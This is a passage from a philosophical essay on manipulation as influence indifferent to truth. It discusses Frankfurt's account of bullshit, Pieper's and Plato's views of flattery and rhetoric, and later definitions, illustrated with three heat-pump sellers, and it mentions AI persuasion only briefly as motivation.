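# Manipulation as influence indifferent to truth, in philosophy and in persuasion by AI

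## What it means to persuade without regard for truth

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that lies somewhere between reasoning with them and forcing them. Until recently few philosophers studied it for its own sake. It came up mostly in medical ethics, where writers on informed consent worried that patients had not really consented if a doctor had manipulated them into saying yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) traces much of the current interest to worries about online technology.

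One idea in this literature is that manipulators do not care about the truth. On this view, a speaker who wants only to move a listener, whether or not the words are true, is already manipulating the listener or on the way to it. Versions of the idea appear in Harry Frankfurt's essay on bullshit (his term for speech produced without concern for the truth), in the Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper's writing on language and power, and in recent work by Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology at Delft. The idea now matters in practice because developers can tune an AI system on whether its messages persuade people, and a message can persuade without being true.

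### Three sellers

Three people sell the same heat pump, an electric machine that warms a house with heat drawn from the air outside. Each tells a different homeowner with a failing gas boiler that the pump will cut their heating bill by a third.

The honest advocate has checked the insulation and radiators, worked through gas and electricity prices, and calculated that the bill will fall by a third. She wants the sale as much as the others do, but she would have dropped the claim if the calculation hadn't supported it. The liar has done the same calculation for his own customer's draughty house and knows that the bill will go up. The last seller has calculated nothing. He says "by a third" because he has noticed that it closes more sales than "by a quarter" or any talk of carbon, and he hasn't considered whether it is true.

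The last seller shows truth-indifference, meaning that he chooses what to say without regard to whether it is true. *Lying and Truthfulness* (2023), a study in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, uses nearly the same phrase for a condition of a whole culture rather than one person. Zubia Landa (2025) points out in *On bullshit and lies* that philosophers have not settled what such indifference is, but the seller is a clear enough case to start from.

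### Influence and its kinds

Influence, the widest term, covers any effect that one person has on what another thinks, feels or does, intended or not. For example, a homeowner sees her neighbour's heat pump running through a cold January and begins to wonder about her own boiler.

Persuasion is influence that someone intends and brings about by communicating, as when an advocate talks a homeowner into wanting a pump. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, adds that the listener must keep some freedom, and takes this to exclude manipulation. Ordinary usage is looser, since people say that a con man persuaded his victim without saying whether the means were fair. The looser sense suits this subject better because it doesn't rule out manipulative persuasion by definition.

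*Rational* persuasion is narrower. McKenna borrows a definition from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas with four conditions: the persuader brings another person to adopt an attitude, the persuader does so only by giving reasons for it, the other person adopts it because of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. The advocate meets these conditions if she shows her sum and the homeowner agrees because of it. If the homeowner agrees because the advocate reminds her of a favourite niece, the third condition fails, even though the advocate showed her the sum.

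Coercion changes a person's options. For example, an installer disconnects the boiler in December and refuses to reconnect it until the homeowner signs. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that influence becomes coercive when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

Lying is traditionally defined as making a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive is traditionally to cause a false belief on purpose, knowing or believing it to be false. Deception doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. A seller can deceive a buyer by saying truthfully that his last customer halved her bill, while leaving out that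 she did it by shutting off the upstairs. But deception has to succeed, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it.

As a first approximation, manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor plain force, though this definition is too broad. It covers a seller who has run out of arguments and keeps sighing that the homeowner's grandchildren will have to live with her choice, until she signs to be rid of the guilt. But it also covers dressing well for a job interview, which gives the interviewer almost no reason to think you are tidy on other days and forces nobody, yet few people would call it manipulation. Philosophers have proposed narrower definitions based on hiddenness, trickery, pressure or the manipulator's attitude, but they do not agree on one.

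### Truth and truthfulness

Truth is a property of statements and truthfulness is a property of speakers, so either can occur without the other. If the advocate has misread a tariff, what she says about it is false, but she is still truthful because she believes it. Philosophers often illustrate the reverse case with Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the guards find the comrade in the cemetery and arrest him, so Ibbieta was untruthful even though what he said was true.

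The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams divided truthfulness into two virtues, Accuracy and Sincerity, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Truth and Truthfulness*. Accuracy is the effort to find out what is true, and Sincerity is telling others what you actually believe. The liar does fairly well on Accuracy, because he worked out the correct answer so that he could avoid giving it, but he fails on Sincerity. The indifferent seller fails on Accuracy because he never tried to find out the answer, and so he has no belief about the bill that he could sincerely express.

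This makes him hard to classify. He does not lie by the traditional definition, because he does not believe that what he says is false. Some philosophers would broaden that definition. Seana Shiffrin holds that people who are agnostic about a claim and assert it without qualification are lying, and Thomas Carson likewise thinks it is enough that the speaker does not believe the claim. Deception raises the same difficulty. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, Michael convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, and the bridge is in fact unsafe. This is not deception by the traditional definition, but it is by Carson's wider one, under which you deceive someone if you intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that you do not share.

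Even on Carson's wider definition, whether the indifferent seller deceives the homeowner depends on luck. He has deceived her about her bill if his sentence is false, but not if her house happens to suit a heat pump. He did the same thing in both cases, and only the loft insulation differs. Anyone who thinks something is wrong with the way he talks to people, however the bill turns out, will want another word for it, and "manipulation" is the obvious candidate.

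A speaker can also manipulate people by saying only true things. McKenna describes a historian who states facts in a neutral tone but picks only those that make a favoured cause look good. McKenna calls the historian manipulative even if every fact is correct.

### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). The two are easy to confuse because calling something manipulation is usually a criticism.

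Whether an act is manipulative and whether it is wrong are separate questions. An interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to learn where a bomb is seems to be using manipulation, but most people would want the interrogator to go ahead. Hardly any philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. A more common view is that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed, so the interrogator should still prefer a non-manipulative method if one is available. Others presume that manipulation is wrong but think that in some cases, such as misdirection in a game, it doesn't count against the action at all. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, treats the concept as morally neutral and suspects that manipulation is often permissible, for instance when parents steer small children who cannot yet follow the reasons.

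Defining manipulation as every influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, and also holding that it is always wrong, leads to the implausible conclusion that nobody may ever influence anyone except by argument or, possibly, by force. So whether the indifferent seller manipulates the homeowner is a separate question from whether he treats her badly. Someone could think that he manipulates her but that this is excusable, say because her old boiler was leaking carbon monoxide, or that he treats her badly without manipulating her.

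### The argument in steps

The case against the indifferent seller runs as follows.

1. He chooses his words for their effect on the homeowner.
2. Nothing in that choice depends on whether the words are true.
3. The homeowner takes the words as information.
4. So what moves her steers her, and what is so does not.

The first premise alone is harmless, since the advocate also chooses her words for effect. She opens with the bill and leaves the refrigerant for later because she wants to be listened to. The argument depends on the second premise, which is best read as a counterfactual claim. If the pump were going to raise the bill, the advocate would have said something else, but the indifferent seller would have said the same thing. If his sentence is true, as it may well be, the homeowner ends up with a correct belief by luck.

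The third premise is needed because plenty of speech ignores truth and misleads nobody. Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* gives the example of a joke about a horse in a bar. The teller neither knows nor cares whether it happened, and everyone present can see that. But when people assert things to each other, they are, in Kotzee's description, cooperatively supplying information, and listeners rely on that. A single sales visit can contain both kinds of speech. When two hardened hagglers tell each other "that is the lowest I can go", each knows the other is bluffing, and Carson argues that neither is then vouching for the statement. The claim about the heating bill is not part of the haggling, and the homeowner cannot easily check it and has no cue to discount it.

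The conclusion is the part of the argument most open to objection. It follows only to the extent that what persuades the homeowner can differ from what is true. Suppose her sister is a heating engineer who will check every figure. A seller who cares only about what works now has to get the figures right, so the truth of the claim affects his choice through the sister. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters good arguments purely because good arguments are the likeliest way to win. Klenk thinks that she still manipulates them. That is not obvious from the four steps alone, since sound reasons do steer her voters as long as sound reasons are what wins.

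### Three readings of the thesis

The word "manipulation" does not occur in the four steps. Drawing a conclusion about manipulation from them requires a further claim, that indifference to truth tends toward manipulation, and "tends toward" can mean at least three things.

It can mean that manipulation consists in indifference. On Klenk's definition, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for it. This is indifference to reasons, while the seller was indifferent to truth. The natural link is that a saving gives the homeowner a reason to buy only if it is real, so a seller who does not care whether it is real does not care whether he is showing her a reason. On this reading he manipulates her as soon as he delivers the line, whether or not her bills later fall. The liar manipulates her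 too, because although he pays close attention to the truth, he does not choose his words to show her what reasons she has. Since this is a claim about what manipulation is, one clear case of either manipulation or such indifference without the other would refute it.

A more modest claim is that indifference removes a check, so people who are indifferent to truth end up using manipulative means more often. Suppose five lines about heat pumps sell far better than all the rest, and three of the five exaggerate the dangers of old boilers. Regard for truth keeps the advocate from using those three, but the indifferent seller has no such restraint and ends up frightening people without having set out to. Harris (2023), in *The Wrong of Bullshit*, reads Frankfurt as saying that speakers who drop their concern for truth are freer in how they persuade, and can use some unscrupulous but effective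 means. This can also happen without a speaker. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes automated tests in which software shows visitors two versions of a web page and keeps whichever gets better results. Through such tests, a designer who wanted only a good page can end up with one that exploits its visitors.

The claim about a missing check concerns frequencies, so any particular indifferent remark may still be innocent. In principle, one could test the claim by counting, but a correlation would not be enough to show that losing the check makes people worse. On Harris's reading of Frankfurt, the aim to manipulate explains the indifference to truth, so indifference and manipulation would occur together even if losing the check had no effect.

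Or the two may be distinct but share a moral fault, for which there are several candidates. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one. The indifferent seller regards his figure of a third in much the same way. Marcia Baron finds in manipulation a kind of recklessness about how one gets others to do what one wants. Harris, writing about indifference to truth, proposes that the fault is negligence, and gives the comparison of a roofer who throws old material down into a busy street without looking. Whether the roofer is lazy, ignorant or malicious, he is at fault for not having looked.

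Someone who takes the thesis this way can say that the seller has wronged the homeowner without deciding whether "manipulated" is the right word, but must also say when the fault is absent. Harris imagines a father who has no idea whether there is an afterlife but tells his grieving daughter about one after her dog dies. He wants to comfort her and, for the moment, does not care whether what he says is true. Harris thinks the father does nothing wrong, but also describes him as benevolently manipulating her.

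## Frankfurt's account of bullshit and the step to manipulation

Most recent writing about speakers like the indifferent seller goes back to *On Bullshit* (2005) by the American moral philosopher Harry Frankfurt, first published as an essay in the journal *Raritan* in 1986 and reissued as a book by Princeton University Press. Frankfurt wanted to know what bullshit is and how it differs from a lie. He promised only a rough account because people use the word too loosely for a precise one, and philosophers still disagree about how to interpret it.

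### The liar and the bullshitter

One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July orator who says that the Founding Fathers, under divine guidance, created a new beginning for mankind. The orator wants his audience to think he is a patriot with deep feelings about his country, and he doesn't much care what they believe about its history. He isn't lying, because he isn't trying to make them believe anything about that history that he thinks is false.

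Frankfurt takes another example from Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. She recalled telling him after a tonsil operation that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein was disgusted and answered that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt thinks this reaction absurdly intolerant, if it happened that way at all, but he also sees a point in it. As Wittgenstein took it, Pascal was describing her feeling without trying to get it right. She wasn't lying, since she did feel bad, and she hadn't made a careless slip. Frankfurt calls this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit.

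A liar can't be so indifferent to the truth. To lie about how much money is in his pocket, he must think he knows the amount, and for the lie to work, it must fit the surrounding facts. Frankfurt describes lying as inserting one falsehood at one point in a system of beliefs. He quotes a father's advice from an Eric Ambler novel, "Never tell a lie when you can bullshit your way through." Bullshitting is freer because the speaker is prepared to make up the surrounding facts as well, so he doesn't have to fit his words to the real ones.

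What the bullshitter says may well be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made. So he distinguishes the liar from the bullshitter by what each hides. Both pretend to be trying to tell the truth, but the liar hides that he is leading his listener away from it, while the bullshitter hides that he is not centrally interested in whether his statements are true. On this account, the indifferent seller need not want the homeowner to have a false belief about her heating bill, but he must hide that he never looked into it.

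### Why bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth"

Frankfurt considers bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", and he gives two arguments for this without separating them. The first is that the bullshitter ignores the authority of the truth, which the honest speaker accepts and the liar defies. For most people, the fact that a statement is false is at least a weak reason not to make it. For the rare liar described by Augustine, who lies for the joy of it, falsity is a reason to make the statement. For the bullshitter, it is no reason either way. The second argument is that someone who makes a habit of asserting whatever suits him may stop paying attention to how things are, while a liar at least has to keep track of the facts.

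Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, challenges the argument about habit with an imaginary advertising team. Ed, Winnie and Edwina make a television commercial that hints, without saying so, that a weight-loss pill is safe and effective. Ed and Winnie know that nobody has shown this, but Edwina has been so busy working out what will sell that she has never considered the question. Yet she isn't losing touch with reality. She may be an expert on constitutional law or German Romantic poetry, and she can't do her job without finding out what viewers are willing to believe. Reitsma calls her indifference "local" and thinks that people with the "global" kind, who have lost touch with facts in general, are much less common than ordinary deceivers.

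This seems right about professionals. Frankfurt gives no evidence for his prediction, and he had himself described people in advertising, public relations and politics who use market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to get every word exactly right. These people know a great deal about their audiences. His argument about authority still holds, since nothing Edwina knows about viewers makes her any more concerned with the truth about the pill. But both arguments are mainly about the speaker, one about her attitude to truth and the other about her own mind. Frankfurt's 1986 case against the bullshitter therefore contains surprisingly little about what he does to his listeners.

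### Does the aim explain the indifference?

Twenty years later, in the sequel *On Truth*, Frankfurt described bullshitters as "attempting by what they say to manipulate the opinions" of the people they address (quoted in the South African Mail & Guardian's *Philosopher seeks truth in sequel to On Bullshit*, 2006). Harris notes in *The Wrong of Bullshit* that this aim is not explicit in the earlier essay. Harris draws a three-part definition from the later book: the speaker is indifferent to whether his assertions are true, he hides this indifference, and he hides it in order to manipulate people. On this account, the speaker loses interest in the truth because he wants his result so badly.

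On this definition the step from bullshit to manipulation is trivial, since an attempt at manipulation is already one of the conditions. It doesn't follow that indifference to truth makes speech manipulative. We could infer an aim to manipulate from such indifference only if we knew that little else produced it, and Frankfurt names another cause. Bullshit is unavoidable, he writes, whenever circumstances require people to talk about what they don't know, and many citizens of democracies feel obliged to have opinions about everything. A dinner guest who offers a view on fisheries policy to fill a silence may not be trying to manipulate anyone.

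Harris also finds that some of Frankfurt's own examples don't fit the later definition. If Pascal spoke mindlessly, she can't have been using her indifference as a tool. The same is true of someone who has given up on objective truth and tries to be true to himself instead. Frankfurt calls this sincerity bullshit, but it may be an honest effort. The definition also implies, oddly, that someone could bullshit for so long that he stopped being a bullshitter, because once he can't tell whether he cares about the truth, he can't be hiding that he doesn't. Harris proposes counting unintentional indifference as bullshit too, which means dropping the aim to manipulate as a condition. The 1986 account is in any case better for testing whether indifference leads to manipulation, because it doesn't make an aim to manipulate part of the definition.

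### A student, some friends and an advertiser

Kotzee illustrates the hasty, poorly thought-out kind of bullshit with a student who hasn't studied for an exam. Suppose she fills two pages on the French Revolution with remarks about deep social forces, without knowing whether any of them are true. In a way she is trying to manipulate the examiner, since she hopes fluent paragraphs will get her a mark that her knowledge doesn't justify. But the examiner is reading to learn about her, not about the French Revolution, and her appearance of knowledge is what may mislead him.

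A case in Cova (2024), *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, helps to separate these. A philosophy student has heard that other specialists reject his teacher's interpretation of a philosopher. He doesn't care who is right, so he writes what the teacher wants to read and passes. He is as indifferent to the truth of his answer as the student who padded hers, but his answer gives the teacher good evidence that he has learned the course, which is the purpose of the exam. Cova thinks it would be very strange to call this bullshitting, and it would be at least as strange to call it manipulation. If the padded answer is manipulative, it is because it gives the examiner false evidence about the student. Her indifference to French history explains how she came to write the answer, but doesn't make it manipulative.

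Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from the idle talk of a bull session, where friends try out remarks about religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound, and everyone understands that the speakers may not believe what they say. As with bullshit, a concern for truth doesn't fully constrain this talk, but Frankfurt doesn't count it as bullshit because nobody pretends that it does. The friends in a bull session also aren't manipulating each other.

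The understanding has to be shared, though. Harris imagines a guest at a departmental potluck asking the person serving whether a dish was made with peanut oil. The server takes this for small talk and says no, without knowing or caring. The guest eats the dish and ends up in hospital. The server was indifferent to the truth and the guest relied on the answer, but this still isn't manipulation, because the server wasn't trying to get the guest to eat anything.

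Suppose a fourth person joins Reitsma's advertising team and checks every sentence of the commercial. The pill does contain green tea, the smiling woman did lose weight in the months after she began taking it, and the man in the white coat does work in a laboratory. The commercial suggests as strongly as before that the pill works. Reitsma would still call it bullshit, because Reitsma identifies one very common kind of bullshitting with deceptive insinuation and is willing to drop indifference to truth from the definition to do so.

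Frankfurt could reply that an advertiser who checks facts only to satisfy the lawyers may still be a bullshitter, since he allows that a bullshitter may attend to the facts so far as they bear on getting away with what he says. But this makes bullshitters of too many people. Cova describes a scientist who wants a Nobel Prize more than he wants the truth, and who tests his theories scrupulously because only true ones will win it. If caring about truth as a means to something else amounts to indifference, the scientist is bullshitting whenever he presents his results, and if it doesn't, the careful advertiser is not a bullshitter. Viewers get the same false idea of the pill in the same way whichever answer is right, so whether the advertiser manipulates them doesn't seem to depend on it.

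### Bullshit that is true, and bullshit that is sincere

Careful bullshit of this sort is common outside advertising. Cova borrows a comedian's example of a French menu offering a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree", which is fish and potatoes. The menu's writer took care to match the name to the dish, and an experienced diner could guess what was coming. Someone who spent two months typing survey answers into a spreadsheet may likewise write on his CV that he was responsible for data management. Cova calls such cases truth-tracking bullshit, and concludes that bullshit should be defined by features of the claim, without reference to the speaker's attitude. On his account, a claim is bullshit if it seems to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked closer would find that it contributes much less. It might turn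 out to be meaningless, obviously false, trivial, impossible to support or irrelevant.

Under this definition, we can't infer manipulation from the fact that a claim is bullshit, because we can't infer anything about the speaker. Even sentences that a program assembles at random can be bullshit, and Cova extends the point to language models. The definition does suggest that people who enjoy bullshit have a motive not to inspect it, since doing so would spoil their enjoyment. Frankfurt worried that bullshitters would lose their interest in truth, and Cova thinks their audiences may lose it too.

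Cova gives a separate account of *bullshitting*, the activity, which is much closer to manipulation. A person is bullshitting if he cares more about the general impression he makes than about which propositions his audience comes to accept, and knows he has no good reason to think the impression is warranted. This covers the careful advertiser and also perfume commercials, many of which make no claims at all. Yet even bullshitting in this sense needn't manipulate anyone. Cova's example of an arms race is the academic reference letter, in which professors write superlatives because other professors do, while fully realising that it is bullshit. A reader who knows this discounts the praise in all the letters, and a professor who knows that she will may only be keeping his student from being at a disadvantage.

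Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, defines bullshit as speech in which the speaker is careless about the evidence, whatever their intention. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers follow certain maxims, one of which is not to say things for which they lack adequate evidence. For Briciu, the subject and setting determine how much evidence is adequate. Having read a reliable newspaper is enough for someone recounting a quarrel between two parties, but not for someone judging a scientific hypothesis. Carelessness differs from indifference, since a person may care a great deal about not infecting others with a virus and still fail to take precautions.

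This allows for honest bullshitters. Briciu borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Wreen, who imagines himself touring the United States to lecture on a system for beating casinos. He has studied the system for years and sincerely believes in it, but it is full of silly errors. Another example is a parent who has done her own research on the internet and tells people that vaccines cause autism. Since neither intends to fool anyone, Briciu classes bullshit with misleading, which people can do by accident, rather than with deceiving.

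If manipulation must be deliberate, these honest bullshitters don't manipulate anyone merely by being careless, but they may still be useful to a manipulator. The parent may have got her belief from a charlatan, and she will probably spread it better than he could. Harris points out that gullible people have no intention to deceive that might give them away, and that they speak to friends and relatives who already trust them. A listener can therefore come to believe what a manipulator wanted her to, even if she heard it only from someone who meant well.

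### Indifference and responsibility

Other philosophers keep indifference to truth in their accounts of bullshit but try to describe it better. By 2002 Frankfurt had accepted that a statement can be both a lie and bullshit, for instance when advertisers who don't care about the truth happen to know that their claim is false. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, ask which liars are also bullshitters. They compare two examples. Jerry would rather watch television than go to Ben's house for dinner, so he tells Ben that he is eating with his mother. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella for his trip to Chicago, so she tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, though she believes the opposite.

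Many people feel that Louise is bullshitting as well as lying and that Jerry is only lying. Stokke and Fallis explore a test that would explain this. In saying something, *p*, a speaker is not guided by the truth if both of these hold:

- if she believed that *p* was true, she would say *p* for reason *R*;
- if she believed that *p* was false, she would say *p* for the same reason *R*.

Louise would talk about the rain to sell the umbrella, whatever she believed about Chicago. Jerry would have said the same thing if he really had been seeing his mother, but then he would have said it because it was true.

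This improves on the simpler idea that an indifferent speaker would have said the same thing anyway, since Jerry would have too. Surprisingly, it also implies that of the three people selling heat pumps, the liar may be a bullshitter as well, though the advocate is not. The liar worked out the homeowner's bill carefully, but he is still a bullshitter if he would have promised the saving for the sake of the sale even had he believed in it.

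The test is only as reliable as our guesses about what people would have been thinking. Stokke and Fallis admit that if Jerry's overriding aim is to avoid dinner at Ben's, he is arguably bullshitting after all. A bigger difficulty for the question about manipulation is that *R* can be anything. Louise wants a sale, but Pascal may only have wanted to sound good-humoured. Jerry gets Ben to give up on the dinner by making him believe something false. This looks about as manipulative as what Louise does to Tom, although Jerry passes the test and she fails it.

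Another definition includes the listener's trust. Easwaran (2023) modifies Frankfurt's account because much language has goals other than truth, and calling all of it bullshit would be absurd. One way to bullshit, in the wording that Stokke and Fallis quote, is to want people to believe you by trusting your honesty when you have no belief about the matter yourself. This definition fits the indifferent seller and accounts for his need for the homeowner's trust. It excludes most liars, who do have a belief about the matter.

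Frankfurt noticed that people forgive bullshit more readily than lies, and he left the reason as "an exercise for the reader". Zubia Landa proposes an explanation based on what she calls discursive responsibility, which roughly means that speakers are answerable for what they say. This responsibility usually pushes people to care about the truth. Liars have to accept this responsibility, but bullshitters are indifferent to it and get away with this because others show them a tolerance they don't show liars. She suggests that this tolerance may depend on the context, how the speaker constructs the utterance, and the speaker's social position.

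The point about construction fits Reitsma's observation that you can accuse a liar by pointing to the sentence he uttered, but an insinuator can answer that he never actually said that. A manipulator would want this protection. The seller could say that heat pumps "typically" save a third and, when the homeowner complains about her first winter's bill, point to the word "typically". But the friends in a bull session openly enjoy the same tolerance, so Zubia Landa's account explains how a manipulator might escape blame for bullshit better than it explains what makes him a manipulator.

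### How much of manipulation this covers

Some people manipulate others while caring a great deal about what is true. Stokke and Fallis describe children who send a stranger two blocks the wrong way to the library, purely for fun. The children need their directions to be false, so they can't be indifferent to the truth. Cova discusses Thomas Carson's example of a politician who opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose voters who support the right to it. Asked whether she would nominate Supreme Court judges who support *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that established that right, she talks about outstanding legal minds and the wisdom of the Founding Fathers, taking care to say nothing false. Carson counts this as bullshit and Briciu doesn't, but either way it is plausibly manipulation, because she is trying to keep those voters by keeping them ignorant of her position.

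So indifference to truth is not necessary for manipulation, and Pascal and the server at the potluck show that it isn't sufficient. Redefining bullshit doesn't solve this problem. Reitsma's deceptive insinuation and Cova's unwarranted impressions come closest to manipulation, but only because they drop indifference to truth as a condition. The accounts that keep some form of indifference or carelessness at the centre still count people as bullshitters when they aren't trying to manipulate anyone.

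Frankfurt does give a good description of one way to manipulate people. The seller wants a sale, and he hides from the homeowner that he chose his figure without regard to whether it was true. His purpose and his concealment matter as much here as his indifference. The advertiser who checks every fact has the same kind of purpose and hides it just as well. He knows which of his sentences are true and, from his research, which ones viewers will read too much into. But he has not asked whether any of them gives viewers a reason to buy the pill, and that is the indifference in Klenk's definition.

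## Pieper's argument that speech cut off from truth becomes power

Frankfurt writes mostly about the bullshitter, but the German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper (1904–1997) was more concerned with the listener. In his short essay *Mißbrauch der Sprache, Mißbrauch der Macht* (1970; published in English in 1992 as *Abuse of Language, Abuse of Power*), he argues that people who speak without regard for truth stop treating their listeners as partners and start trying to control them. He took the idea from Plato, who often wrote about the sophists, travelling teachers who charged high fees to show young Greeks how to win arguments.

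### Persuasion without knowledge

Gorgias was one of the two most famous sophists of Socrates' lifetime. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates asks him what he is an expert in, and Gorgias answers that he produces persuasion in courts and assemblies. Socrates then distinguishes two kinds of persuasion. An arithmetic teacher persuades his pupils by giving them knowledge, but an orator gives a crowd only belief, since nobody could teach so many people about justice in so short a time.

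Gorgias recalls visiting patients with his brother Herodicus, a physician, and persuading them to accept medicine, surgery or cauterization when Herodicus could not. He adds that if a city were electing a public physician, a good speaker would beat a real doctor. Socrates replies that this would work only with people who know no medicine, so "the ignorant is more persuasive with the ignorant than he who has knowledge." He adds that the orator needn't know the truth about anything if he can seem to know it. Gorgias thinks this is "a great comfort" because it saves him from having to learn the other arts.

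Socrates later tells Polus, a younger admirer of Gorgias, that rhetoric is a branch of flattery, like cookery, rather than an art. The cook passes off what tastes good as what is good for you, and if he competed with a doctor before a jury of children, the doctor would starve. The cook can't explain why his dishes have the effects they do, because he has only learned from experience what people like. Rhetoric does the same to the soul as cookery does to the body, and "aims at pleasure without any thought of the best".

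Socrates complains that the orator doesn't know what he is talking about and doesn't care whether his listeners end up better off. A speaker can have one of these faults without the other. Gorgias knew no medicine, but his brother did, and the patients Gorgias persuaded to accept treatment presumably needed it. A speaker who knows his subject thoroughly can still tell people only what they enjoy hearing. Pieper's argument draws more on the complaint that the orator doesn't care.

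### Why a speaker might need the truth

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates asks whether a good speaker must know the truth about his subject. Phaedrus has heard that it is enough to know what the audience will approve. Socrates imagines that neither of them knows what a horse is, but that he knows Phaedrus thinks it is the tame animal with the longest ears. Socrates could then give a speech on the military uses of the horse and persuade Phaedrus to go to war on a donkey. That would merely be ridiculous, he says, but an orator who can't tell good from evil could persuade a whole city to do evil in the same way.

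Socrates imagines Rhetoric as a woman he has treated too roughly, and he lets her defend herself. She says she never forced anyone to learn to speak without knowing the truth. She advises people to learn the truth first and then come to her, because knowing it is not enough to persuade anyone. Phaedrus rightly finds this reasonable.

Socrates also makes the stronger claim that even a deceiver needs to know the truth. People mistake things for others that resemble them, so a deceiver misleads them by moving in small steps from one thing to another like it, and only someone who knows what things are really like can choose the steps. This fits the liar who sells heat pumps, but not the indifferent seller, who learned only what homeowners respond to. Socrates would call that a knack rather than an art, but it does close sales, so the argument shows at most that persuasion without knowledge is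 a cruder skill.

The speaker must also know the listener's soul. Someone who can administer drugs but doesn't know to whom, when or how much is not a physician. In the same way, an orator has to learn what kinds of people there are, what kinds of speech move each of them, and how to recognise which kind he is addressing. Socrates wants this knowledge to serve a speaker who also knows the truth, but a speaker who doesn't care about the truth could have it too, and it would make him harder to resist.

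Socrates also considers the rival view of the rhetorician Tisias, who holds that nobody in a law court cares about truth, only about what is convincing, so a speaker should stick to what seems probable. In his example, a weak but brave man has beaten and robbed a strong coward, and Tisias advises both men to replace the facts with something that sounds more likely. The weak man should ask the court how someone like him could have attacked someone like that. The coward, who doesn't want to admit his cowardice, should say that several men attacked him.

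### The two tasks of words

Pieper's own argument is short, and its steps are roughly these.

1. Words make something real known.
2. They make it known to someone.
3. So a speaker who gives up on what is real has nothing to make known, and is no longer communicating.
4. The listener then stops being a partner and becomes an object for the speaker to work on.

Pieper defends the link between the two tasks in a passage that Edvard Lorkovic quotes in VoegelinView's *The Misuse and Abuse of Words*. Even when we think we are simply describing a fact, we are always describing it to somebody, so the other person is "already in the picture". The link survives honest error, because a mistaken speaker is still trying to show the listener how things are, and the listener can correct him. Lying breaks the link, and Pieper calls a lie "the opposite of communication" because it withholds from another person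 his share of reality.

Pieper thinks disregard for truth in speech is serious because he believes people need truth. Word on Fire's *Human Dignity and the Abuse of Language* (2024) quotes three statements in which he sums up Plato's view: a good human life consists in seeing things as they are and acting accordingly, truth nourishes everyone, and truth lives in conversation. If this is right, talking to people without regard for truth deprives them of something they need.

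The weakest step in the argument is the one from disregarding reality to disregarding the listener. Lorkovic argues that the listener is part of reality, so a speaker who disregards reality disregards the listener too. But a speaker can disregard one part of reality while attending to another. The indifferent seller disregards the facts about the heating bill, but he watches the homeowner closely and may know more about her fears than the honest advocate does.

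Pieper has a better defence. The homeowner wants to know what will happen to her bill, but that doesn't affect what the seller says, because he chooses his words to get her to sign. His reply sounds like an answer to her question, but he isn't answering it. This defence requires only that the listener wants to know something and believes the speaker is telling her, so it doesn't depend on Pieper's whole theory of human life.

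### What Pieper means by flattery

Pieper takes the word "flattery" from the *Gorgias* and applies it to far more than compliments. He imagines telling a colleague that he has read the colleague's recent article and is fascinated by it. If he hasn't read it, the remark is untrue, but Pieper says that this does not yet make it flattery. The remark can also be flattery even if he has read the article and is fascinated. He is flattering his colleague if he has an ulterior motive and what he says "is designed to get something from him". The colleague then "ceases to be my partner" and becomes an object to manipulate and control.

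This example is a problem for Pieper's argument. Someone who invents the compliment only to cheer up a colleague has given up on making reality known, so by step 4 he should be treating the colleague as an object. Yet Pieper says this isn't flattery. Pieper can still object that the speaker is lying, and so withholding the colleague's share of reality, but that is a separate objection. The sincere admirer who wants a favour uses his colleague without saying anything false. So the speaker's motive seems to determine whether the listener becomes an object, and truth looks almost irrelevant.

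The motive can't be enough to make someone a flatterer either, since nearly everyone who speaks wants something. The honest advocate wants to sell a heat pump, and a patient who describes his chest pains wants the doctor to treat them. If that made them flatterers, calling someone a flatterer would no longer identify a fault.

Much depends on the word "designed". Pieper goes on to say that the flatterer concentrates on the other person's weaknesses and on whatever may appeal to that person, so his motive determines what he says. The advocate visited the homeowner because she wants a sale, but she says "a third" because of her calculation. On this reading, the admirer who wants a favour is a flatterer only if he would have praised the article whatever he thought of it. Truth matters again, because the test is whether it affects what the speaker says. This is close to the test that Stokke and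 Fallis propose for bullshitting, except that Pieper's speaker must also want something from the listener.

That seems to be the strongest form of the view, though it is tidier than what Pieper wrote. He doesn't ask what the admirer would have said about a bad article, but moves straight from the motive to the object. Other personalists, who hold that nobody may merely use a person, say more about that step.

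### From flattery to propaganda

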